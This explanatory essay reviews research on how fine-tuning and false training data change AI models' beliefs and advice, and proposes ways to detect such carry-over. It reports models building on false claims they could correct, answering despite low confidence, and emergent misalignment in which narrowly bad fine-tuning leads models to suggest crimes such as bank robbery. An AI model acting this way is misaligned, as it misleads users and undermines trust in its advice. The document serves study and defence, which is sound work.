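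For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that the researchers got from all the other answers combined. Direct questions did worse in the poisoning experiments, perhaps because the model had to choose between a true and a false statement rather than give a number for the particular case.

High concordance doesn't prove that a model bases its decision on its estimate. It might have learned a rule to recommend screening for everyone over 60, and separately learned to give older people higher probabilities. It would then mostly recommend screening for patients with higher estimates, but a false belief that lowered the estimates wouldn't change its recommendations.

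Other results make that explanation less likely for the strongest models. When a prompt stated a threshold, GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions changed close to that threshold, which a fixed rule about age could not produce. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the curve to decisions under two ways of stating the stakes, then used it to predict decisions under the third, in a subject they had left out of the fitting. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models.

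A variant of their repeated-reasoning experiment came closer to testing a belief shift, because the patient stayed the same while the model's estimate varied. They asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different pieces. However, the reasoning text could have influenced the estimate and the decision separately, so this result isn't conclusive either.

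In weaker models, the implied threshold depended on the wording. It was often higher for accepting a bet than for recommending screening with equivalent stakes. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. Either way, the same shift in belief could change such a model's advice under one description of the stakes but not under another.

### Answering when the penalty is high

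Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also varied the stakes, but their models hardly responded. The models could answer an exam question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. By the same reasoning as in the kidney case, a model with confidence *c* in its answer should give it when

*c* > λ/(1 + λ).

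With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to about 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

The researchers tried penalties up to 100 on three sets of questions. Even on the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, the models almost never abstained. Their decisions should have changed with the penalty. Their stated confidence did not change, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't make an answer any more likely to be right.

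The table shows results for six of the ten models on the hardest set, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The third column gives the share of decisions that fit the model's stated confidence. The last column compares the score from the model's own decisions with the score when the researchers applied the rule on its behalf. The researchers scaled these scores so that they can be compared across penalties.

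| Model | Average stated confidence (%) | Decisions that fit the rule (%) | Score, model's decisions → rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 61.9 | −0.775 → −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 93.5 | 49.2 | −0.790 → −0.369 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8 | 40.3 | −0.517 → −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0 | 25.6 | −0.537 → −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6 | 19.2 | −0.688 → −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76.1 | 11.9 | −0.610 → −0.033 |

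The third column favours overconfident models. A model that always reported 99% confidence and answered every question would fit the rule perfectly at a penalty of 10, however many answers it got wrong. GPT-5-nano fits the rule poorly partly because it reports lower confidence but still answers.

Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Applying the rule outside the model improved every score, which suggests that the stated confidence contained useful information that the models weren't using in their decisions. But the rule can't make up for stated confidence that is too high, and all the improved scores were still below zero, which is what a program that always abstained would have scored.

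Wang and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence may not be its actual belief, and that a hidden estimate might fit its decisions better. Such an estimate would make the decisions more consistent but no more sensible. A model would have to be 99% sure of its answers to justify answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, and it gets most of these questions wrong.

These results may differ from Smolin and Wilder's because the kidney prompts offer a choice between two recommendations, while the exam lets the model give no answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that models strongly tend to answer whatever the consequences. A belief shift that only makes a model less sure of itself may therefore lower the confidence it reports without stopping it from giving advice.

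### When the look of the evidence changes the decision

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models 40 questions whose answers no one could know in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each question was on behalf of an imaginary client, and the models could give a probability, search the web or decline.

The models gave a prediction 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, 14.8% when also shown two recent prices, and 54.0% when shown a full panel of technical indicators. Meanwhile, the average distance of their stated probability from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The predictions they gave with the full panel scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

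The 48-point rise in commitment, against 3 points in the other measure, is weaker evidence that action and belief diverge than it looks, because Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even "52%". If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel is 7.5%. Most of the increase therefore came from models that began to give nearly even odds instead of declining to answer. A client could still mistake such an answer for real analysis, but it gives little reason to buy or sell.

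The probability that the price will rise may also be the wrong belief to measure, because the decision to decline depends on whether the model treats the price as predictable. In a smaller experiment with cryptocurrency prices, Aggarwal raised the number of indicators from none to seven. The share of responses that made a prediction rose from 0% to 50.0%, and the models' average reported predictive advantage rose from 2.0 to 14.1, so a relevant belief did change with the action. But in a test of six open models, 89% of the predictions came with a report of almost no advantage.

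Aggarwal also replaced the figures in the panel with figures from other dates. Models gave predictions 37.6% of the time with real figures, 36.8% when every figure was false, and 24.5% with a shorter panel. The paper sometimes describes the shorter version as no panel at all, but its methods section lists several figures in it. The models had no way to detect the false figures, so unsurprisingly they made predictions about as often with either full panel. The more important result is that real indicators made the models predict the later price more often without giving them any useful information about it.

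Individual models differed widely from these averages. Three versions of Claude account for most of the increase. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 4.2% with the shorter panel to 62.5% with the full one. Four of the 12 models never gave a prediction in this experiment, and three nearly always did. Most responses from one of the four were unreadable, and Aggarwal counted those as giving no prediction.

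Telling the models to consider first whether the question was predictable cut predictions with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut them only to 47.6%. When asked to classify the questions, the models called them unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and they then almost never made a prediction. The models could recognize that a question was unpredictable, but their decisions reflected this mainly after they had written it down. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model used a false capital to choose a currency only after naming the capital.

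A model's advice may change even when its beliefs do not. If a model reads a false market report and then starts to recommend shares, it may have accepted the report's claims, or it may have become more likely to answer because the prompt contains professional-looking data. Testing it with a second report that has the same layout but no relevant claim would help to distinguish between these explanations.

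### Building on an error the model can correct

People often include mistaken facts in their requests. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 requests that each contain a factual error. They gave each request first alone, then with the kind of detail people include when they delegate work, such as its purpose, format and length, and an instruction to add nothing extra.

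When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. But it described a 2008 debut when the same request was part of a literature review with a set format. Chen and colleagues use the term "correction suppression" for cases where a model corrects a false claim in a standalone request but builds on it in a routine task.

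The models corrected between 80.0% and 99.0% of the errors when given the requests alone. The researchers then tried up to ten task versions of each request and counted a correction as suppressed if the model accepted the error without hedging in at least one of them. The suppression rate was 89.6% for GPT-5.1, 84.0% for DeepSeek V3.2, 82.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 81.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It was just under 50% for two small open models, 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

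Ten attempts make a failure much easier to find. If a model accepts an error with probability *q* in each version, independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

In a separate comparison of all 300 errors, with all the added details combined in one request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0%, and DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 60.0%. Putting Claude's *q* = 0.04 into the formula gives 33.5%, close to its suppression rate of 31.0%. The headline rates therefore measure how often some ordinary wording can make a model fail, while the lower figures better indicate how often a single request does.

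Giving a reason for the task raised acceptance of the errors by only 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.9 points for a length limit and 10.1 for an instruction to add nothing extra. When told to state the claim as fact without caveats, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97.3% of the errors, but here the user had asked for the behaviour that counts as a failure in the test. A good adviser would still mention a wrong date, but following such an order is a different fault from failing to notice the error.

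Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error internally. In Qwen3.5-9B, the activity at the words of the false claim was almost identical with and without the task details, and the model assigned those words about the same probability in both cases. This is weak evidence, because the same words may produce similar activity in many settings whether or not the model treats them as false. The model's corrections in response to the plain requests are better evidence that it had the knowledge.

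In this model, an instruction to check facts restored the correction in 20.5% of the 134 suppressed cases. Pushing the model's activity in a direction associated with correcting raised that to 58.2%, but lowered the model's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6% to 61.0%.

Correction suppression limits what a developer gains by repairing a false belief. A model might say, when asked, that kidney disease also occurs without diabetes or high blood pressure, but may still write a 100-word leaflet telling people without those conditions that they needn't worry if a clinic requests one. Tight instructions might also sometimes keep a falsehood planted in the model out of its answer, but Chen and colleagues tested only errors that came from the user.

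### Information a model has but does not use

Stated beliefs can be inaccurate, so some researchers compare a model's actions with its internal activity instead. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play simple games in which the models had to infer their opponents' strategies. Linear probes of the models' internal activity usually recovered hidden facts about the game, such as how often an opponent chose each move, more accurately than the models reported them.

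The researchers then calculated the best reply to the strategy the probe had decoded. In repeated games with two possible moves, this reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. When the researchers pushed the models' activity towards a different belief about the opponent, play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was weaker in some other games.

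A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Sobotka and colleagues trained their probes on the true answers, so the probes will find any readable trace of those answers. They also told the models to reply with a single letter, so the models couldn't reason in writing, and their replies partly reflected a preference for certain letters regardless of the game. These conditions differ greatly from Smolin and Wilder's, whose prompts all ask for reasoning before the answer.

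The maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues suggests that reasoning strongly affects how closely a model's actions follow its beliefs. The belief-action gap, their measure of the value lost by the model's moves, was more than 40% smaller when the model could reason first. The probes read the model's position less accurately after the reasoning, so its actions became more consistent with its apparent belief even though that belief did not become sharper.

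The researchers also replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another position in the maze. The model then gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 60–67%, and its original move 13–17%. Small targeted edits to the model's internal activity produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no better than random edits. In this model, the written reasoning influenced the move far more than the internal activity the researchers edited.

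If advice works the same way, a planted belief is more dangerous, but also easier to notice, once the model writes it into its reasoning. However, this evidence comes from one model in one maze, and the link between facts and actions was weak even during reasoning. In the decisions examined, the model's preferred move changed 682 times, but its answers to simple questions about the maze became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of those cases.

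### How researchers record the conclusion

Part of the apparent gap comes from how researchers read a model's answers. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared the decision in their explanation with the action they took. One program searched the explanation for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. By that method, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0% of the time.

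When the program instead read a line on which the model had to state its decision, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Explanations usually mention several possible actions, and the phrase search often picked one that the model had considered and rejected. Aggarwal's work had a similar problem. Results from two programs that accepted slightly different labels for the decision differed by up to 100 percentage points for some combinations of model and condition.

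The poker result does not show that belief and action always agree. The decision line and the action appear a few words apart in the same response, so we would expect them to usually agree. Smolin and Wilder ask for the probability and the decision in separate prompts, which is a harder test. Better reading of answers also can't explain why models keep answering when the penalty is 100.

In Wang's study, the model's written conclusion still didn't always follow from its reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed, the rule for acting and its decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, the decision broke the rule the model had just written. In one case, it estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7%. Under that rule, it should have raised, but it called, on the grounds that its hand was marginal.

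Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were on the cautious side. The rule was crude, and calling may sometimes have been the better play, but the pattern is far too one-sided to come from random slips in comparing two numbers. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They were much less common in DeepSeek-Reasoner, where they made up 8% of classifiable errors.

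In the terms of Smolin and Wilder's curve, Claude Haiku 4.5's implied threshold for raising was higher than the one it stated. An adviser with the same habit might say that it recommends a test when its estimate is above one third, but not actually recommend one until the estimate reaches one half. If its estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.36, its advice would not change, even though under its stated rule it should start recommending the test.

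### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. Stronger models fit Smolin and Wilder's curve better, and Yamin and colleagues found only a small discrepancy between the strongest models' probabilities and diagnoses. For stronger models, a measured change in the estimate should therefore be a useful guide to changes in the recommendation. In weaker models, carry-over is likely to be less consistent and to depend more on wording.

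But a model's general ability does not predict whether it will decline or correct. GPT-5.1 had a higher suppression rate than the 9-billion-weight Qwen model. On Aggarwal's later questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the unpredictable ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. Haiku had answered more often than Opus on the share and cryptocurrency panels used to test false figures. A developer would have to test each model on the kind of request its users make.

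The task probably explains more of how closely recommendations follow beliefs. They follow most closely when the prompt offers two recommendations, states the stakes and leaves room to reason, and least closely when the right response is to withhold an answer or contradict the user. A model that acquires a false belief about a patient's risk is therefore more likely to change its screening recommendation than a model that loses confidence is to stop giving advice. Guess the Capital fits this pattern, since its short yes-or-no answers only weakly reflected the capital the model had been trained to believe was correct.

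The studies also measure different relationships. Smolin and Wilder mostly compare many cases with one another, while Aggarwal changes the evidence for a single question. A model can rank a healthy 30-year-old below a diabetic 75-year-old in both its estimates and its recommendations, yet fail to adjust its recommendation properly when its estimate for either patient changes slightly. High concordance across patients may therefore overstate carry-over, which depends on how recommendations respond to such changes.

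Smolin and Wilder's curve could help measure directly how closely a model's recommendations follow its beliefs. A developer could ask the model the same questions about the same patients before and after training. If *z* fell while *a* and *b* stayed the same, a change in belief would account for the change in advice. If *z* stayed the same and the implied threshold rose, the model would have become more reluctant to recommend a test without changing its view of the patients. However, the stated probability fixes the scale of *z*, so training that altered only how a model reports probabilities would look like a change in its threshold. Smolin and Wilder did not alter any model's beliefs by training, so it is unknown whether *a* and *b* would stay the same when training gives a model a false belief.

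## When training changes a model's outlook and not a single fact

Training can change a model's advice even when the estimate behind it stays the same. In the kidney example, the model treats a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, so it recommends the test when its estimate is above one third. It stops recommending the test for the 70-year-old man if its estimate for him falls from 0.36 to 0.30. It also stops if the estimate stays at 0.36 but training makes it treat a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad as a needless test, which raises the threshold to 0.40.

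Training can change a model's dispositions, meaning how it acts on what it treats as true, as well as its beliefs. A model might recommend a test less often because it now estimates a lower risk of illness, which is a changed belief, or because it now recommends the test only at a higher risk, which is a changed disposition. Dispositions also include the weight a model gives to different harms, its readiness to answer and the character it adopts. They can affect far more advice than a single fact does. A false belief about kidneys mainly affects advice about kidneys, but a model that gives little weight to missed illness might also advise against cancer tests that its training never mentioned.

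### Political and commercial slants

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* examined how far a political slant spreads. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topic, but the slant still affected their results on the gender-bias test. Training on factual documents did not have such broad effects, possibly because conversations train the model to express a view itself, while documents only describe the world.

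Training text can shift a model's political outlook without being openly political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose, but one set leaned right and another left. A judge model then rated the political lean of the trained models' answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Those answers moved in the direction of the economics training, while answers to neutral questions, such as ones about jigsaw puzzles, hardly moved.

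Ordinary business data had nearly as large an effect. Training on 62 questions about topics like pricing and investment portfolios produced about three quarters of the shift. Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, which explained individual problems in terms of wider structures, produced 90% of the leftward shift. Even economics answers meant to be balanced moved the model to the right.

Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, shifted about a fifth as far to the right and half as far to the left. Some of what spreads may also reflect word association more than a political outlook, since the right-trained models became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise.

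Developers also cannot always predict the direction in which a model's outlook will change. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one trained to favour coastal teams and the other southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, the two models gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, and both occasionally gave radical answers.

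Tone alone can affect advice. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing their content. A model trained on them pushed back less against users with dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with the original model's 0.74. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the trained one sympathised and called the wish to take "decisive action" understandable. Training on marketing copy for supplements, in which research supported every claim, lowered the score to 0.59.

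The judge also rated the wellness-trained model's health answers as much more credulous. But it also rated the model's answers to control questions as more credulous, by more than half as much, so the health rating partly reflects style.

### Reactions written from a belief about oneself

Developers often give a chatbot a character by training it on things the character might say. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated what else this training teaches the model. They drew on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck's model holds that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react, cope, remember and explain events.

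GPT-4o wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. It wrote about 343 reactions for each of the six beliefs, and they almost never named the belief. The researchers then trained ten open models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

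They tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one per belief. On kinds of question that training had not covered, such as how someone copes or explains a failure, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31–41% of the time, up from 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this shift. Training on "unlovable" was less precise, since it raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

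The trained belief persisted in all ten models and all three settings. Each time, the model chose it more often than chance would predict among the three beliefs that shared its negative or positive outlook. In the training setting, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. In the other two settings, the model had either no standing instructions or an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the shift was 44–88% as large as in the training setting.

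Much of the shift did not depend on the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23.3 to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The questionnaire may partly measure a general preference for certain kinds of reply.

The effects on other tasks are harder to explain that way. On multiple-choice factual questions, models trained on "incapable" gave "I don't know" a probability 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points higher than models trained on "capable" did. Without that option, the two groups' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. On questions that both answered correctly, the "incapable" models were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" when it was offered. The phrase appeared in only four of their 343 training replies, so they had not simply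 copied it.

A separate control with 200 factual questions gave a similar result for Llama and Gemma, where accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with negative beliefs than with positive ones, so its knowledge did not stay entirely intact. Models trained on "worthless" were also 6.9 to 15.3 points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on "worthy". All these comparisons are between two trained models, so they don't show how far either moved from the original.

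Wu and colleagues tested replies to 40 messages from users in distress. After training on the neutral reactions, Llama 3.1 8B suggested seeking help 33 percentage points less often than before, and Qwen3-8B 23 points less often. None of the six beliefs caused this change, which the researchers attribute to training a model to speak as a person. A developer who trains a companion chatbot to sound more human could cause the same change without including any bad advice in the training data.

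### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one. Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

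Wu and colleagues tested three of those published models, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, on eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. The model trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 17.4% of the time, the one trained on sports advice 9.5%, and the one trained on medical advice 8.9%. Models trained on beliefs about themselves gave such answers at most 0.1% of the time. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used a different set of 24 questions and found that three other models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 6% to 12.6% of the time, compared with zero before training.

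Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Each set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things.

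Later work suggests that these percentages are not fixed for any field. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while a different 5% produced only 20%. It also found that the most influential examples differ between model families. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training text.

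The form of the training text also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. This resembles the difference between political conversations and factual documents. The experiments, most of which use synthetic answers, may therefore overstate the risk from ordinary web text.

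### What the training strengthens

A common explanation is that training on bad advice strengthens a character the model already learned in pre-training, from text by or about malicious people. Adopting that character may be an easier way to predict 6,000 harmful answers than learning to be harmful only about medicine. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a toxic persona, that increased in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

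*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of training shared a small set of directions in the model's activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activity before fine-tuning which questions it would later answer badly.

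*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining this with human-like personas and argues for studying it as ordinary generalisation from training data. The two views may be closer than they sound. Blocking and adding directions shows that something already in the model carries the effect, but not that it is a character. Whatever it is, it responds to the intent the text implies, since Betley and colleagues' insecure code largely stopped causing misalignment when the training presented the same code as material for a security course.

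The character need not be malicious. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to give outdated names for birds. On unrelated subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. If it answered medical questions with the same outlook, its advice could be dangerously old-fashioned.

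### Whether the model still has the right facts

A model that gives bad medical advice may hold false beliefs about medicine, or it may know the facts and advise badly anyway. If its beliefs have changed, it should also get the relevant facts wrong when asked directly, and its advice should improve when the prompt supplies the correct facts. If only its disposition has changed, it should answer factual questions as accurately as before, and supplying the facts should help little.

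The pattern across patients could also distinguish the two. A model that underestimates kidney disease in everyone would still recommend tests to the patients it considers most at risk. A model disposed to cause harm might instead recommend them to the patients it considers least at risk, so its advice would be worst where it judged risk most accurately. In Smolin and Wilder's curve, *b* would then be negative. Their statistical model rules out negative values in advance, so it would need to be changed to detect this.

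The "I don't know" result resembles a changed disposition, since the models could answer but declined to. But it may also involve a false belief about their own reliability, because a model that expects to be wrong has a reason not to answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, confidence changed with all the negative beliefs, while "I don't know" answers rose most with "incapable", so lower confidence alone probably doesn't explain the rise.

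Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested the question most directly for emergent misalignment in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Among models trained on the mathematics answers, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability. The trained models wrote wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answers higher probabilities.

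The researchers then trained models on false versions of 12 news events. They used a linear probe to measure how much more strongly each model still represented the true version as true than the false one. The larger this gap, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The training answers came either from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, or from a model given a detailed story in which the falsehood was true. For 11 of the 12 events, the answers from the model given the story caused less misalignment.

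Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that asserting something the model doesn't believe seems to cause the misalignment. Their data also fit another explanation. Answers from a model told to hide the truth may carry traces of concealment, and training on them could teach concealment directly. A simple classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart by their wording. Even when the true version survived equally well, misalignment rose more slowly with the story, so belief was not the only factor.

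OpenAI's results fit the conclusion less well. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on almost comically wrong advice, which a model should be less likely to believe. This may be partly because models trained on the comic advice gave absurd answers more often, and the researchers excluded those answers as incoherent.

There is also evidence that some beliefs do change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used probes to compare models before and after training on bad medical advice. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in Llama 3.3 70B. When the same model was trained to play historical characters, the scores of statements those characters would have believed rose by only 0.05. The model trained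 on bad medical advice defended its false claims in 56% of challenges, compared with 35% for ordinary truths, and reasoned from the false claims in 82% of follow-up questions.

Results for neutral statements hardly changed, so the training did not simply damage the model's sense of what is true. Endorsing a tyrant is partly a value judgment, however, so some of the rise may reflect a change in disposition rather than belief. The probes may also detect how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

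These findings are compatible, because a model could keep most ordinary facts while its views on morally charged subjects shift along with its character. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) adds that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than they did before training. Learning wrong medical facts would not, by itself, obviously cause that change.

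On balance, the evidence suggests that emergent misalignment is mainly a change in disposition. The evidence is weaker for medical advice, because the best test of whether models kept their knowledge used other subjects. General exam scores can't replace a medical test. Almost all of Graham and colleagues' models scored within one point of the original on a mathematics test, but that is weak evidence that a model still knows when a patient needs a doctor.

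### What a repair has to change

A developer who mistakes a changed disposition for a false belief may spend time trying to restore facts the model never lost. In Tian and Rizoiu's small trial, stating the true capital in the prompt restored the right choices, but this would probably help less with a model that already has the right answer and gives a different one.

Training can repair a model's disposition without containing any of the relevant facts. After insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI eliminated the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples, and even examples unrelated to alignment could reverse the effect. By contrast, the false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's models persisted through further geography training that left out the affected countries. This difference is a reason to think that emergent misalignment is not mainly a collection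 of false beliefs.

Such quick repairs may be less reliable than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples also seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced this largely to differences in answer length. After they evened out the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also cite a finding that later harmless training can hide misalignment from general tests even though it persists on prompts that resemble the original training data. A model trained on bad medical advice might then pass a general test, such as a question about ruling the world, and still mislead patients.

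Cleaning the data before training avoids some of these problems. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared correcting bad medical advice in a training set with deleting it. Correcting a quarter of the answers lowered the misalignment rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 9.0 points, while deleting a quarter lowered it by only 1.7, which may be noise. Correction could work by supplying true facts or by showing the model a good adviser, so a developer can use it without knowing whether false facts or a bad example caused the misalignment. Adding an equal amount of general assistant data was a less dependable remedy for the political slants that Graham and colleagues studied. The model trained toward the left kept about half its shift, though the one trained toward the right kept much less.

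Finding the data to rewrite is harder when nothing in it looks harmful. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' tests, a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any set of false news and a judge model at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the bad medical and financial advice. The researchers suggest checking whether a model believes an update as well as whether it repeats it. If the update is true, this is a reason to explain the new fact and its consequences to the model rather than only drill it to state the fact. The researchers trained models only on questions and answers, so it is unknown whether training on synthetic documents would avoid the side effect.

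## Detecting carry-over by testing the advice

Safety filters flagged almost none of the false news in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' training sets, so a developer can't count on finding false text before a model learns from it. The developer can still test the finished model's advice. Outsiders can do part of this testing, since it requires only the model's outputs.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer has updated a medical model with new text and worries that the update taught it that kidney disease hardly ever occurs without diabetes or high blood pressure. The test has four steps:

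1. Write a set of realistic cases and fix the right advice for each before running any model. The US panel found too little evidence for a general rule on kidney screening, so here the right advice might come from a clinic's written policy.
2. Ask three questions about each case, each in a new conversation. The direct question is whether the disease occurs in people who have neither condition. A related question is how many of 1,000 such people aged 70 have it. The advice question is whether to test this particular man, and it doesn't mention the claim.
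3. Put the same questions to the model as it was before the update. Ask each one several times, because models partly choose their words at random.
4. Repeat the test with a matched control, which has read the same update with true statements in place of the false ones.

Asking each question in a new conversation prevents one answer from influencing the next. Some of the advice questions should also look like routine work, such as drafting a short leaflet, because in such tasks models often build on errors that they would correct if asked about them directly.

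The developer should also decide in advance how to score the answers. Tian and Rizoiu asked a Llama model for 12 capitals and counted one false answer under a rule that accepted only a bare city name. Under a looser rule, which they added after seeing the outputs, they counted six in the same replies.

The matched control shows which failures come from the training itself. After Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on true capitals, it still answered all 12 direct questions correctly. But when they asked it which group of cities contained a capital, "A" or "B", it repeated a passage of training text on all 768 prompts. The version trained on false capitals gave unusable replies to 648 of them. Without the control, an auditor could easily have blamed those failures on the false capitals.

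Comparing a model only with its original version can also hide damage. On the MMLU exam, with five worked examples in the prompt, a Qwen model trained on a false capital scored 72.08% and the original scored 72.07%. The matched control scored 73.24%, so the false content may have lowered the score by about 1.2 points. One control may not be enough, because in another training run, tested without worked examples, the control itself did badly, scoring about 10 points below the model trained on the false capital.

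### Subtracting ordinary disagreement

Even two models trained on the same true text will sometimes give different advice. To allow for this, Tian and Rizoiu trained two such models, A and B, with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). They compared both with P, the model trained on the false text. Let *T*(X, Y) be the share of all cases in which model X gives the right advice and model Y gives the suspected wrong advice. Then

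excess change = *T*(A, P) − ½[*T*(A, B) + *T*(B, A)].

*T*(A, P) includes some cases that would have changed anyway, and the bracketed term estimates how many. This term averages both directions because neither clean model is a more natural starting point.

Suppose a developer tests the models on 300 patients who should all get a kidney test, and the suspected wrong advice is not to test. Between A and P, 15% of the patients lose the right recommendation. Between the clean models, 9% lose it in one direction and 7% in the other, an average of 8%. The excess change is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. Ordinary disagreement would account for about 24 of the 45 patients who lost the recommendation, leaving about 21.

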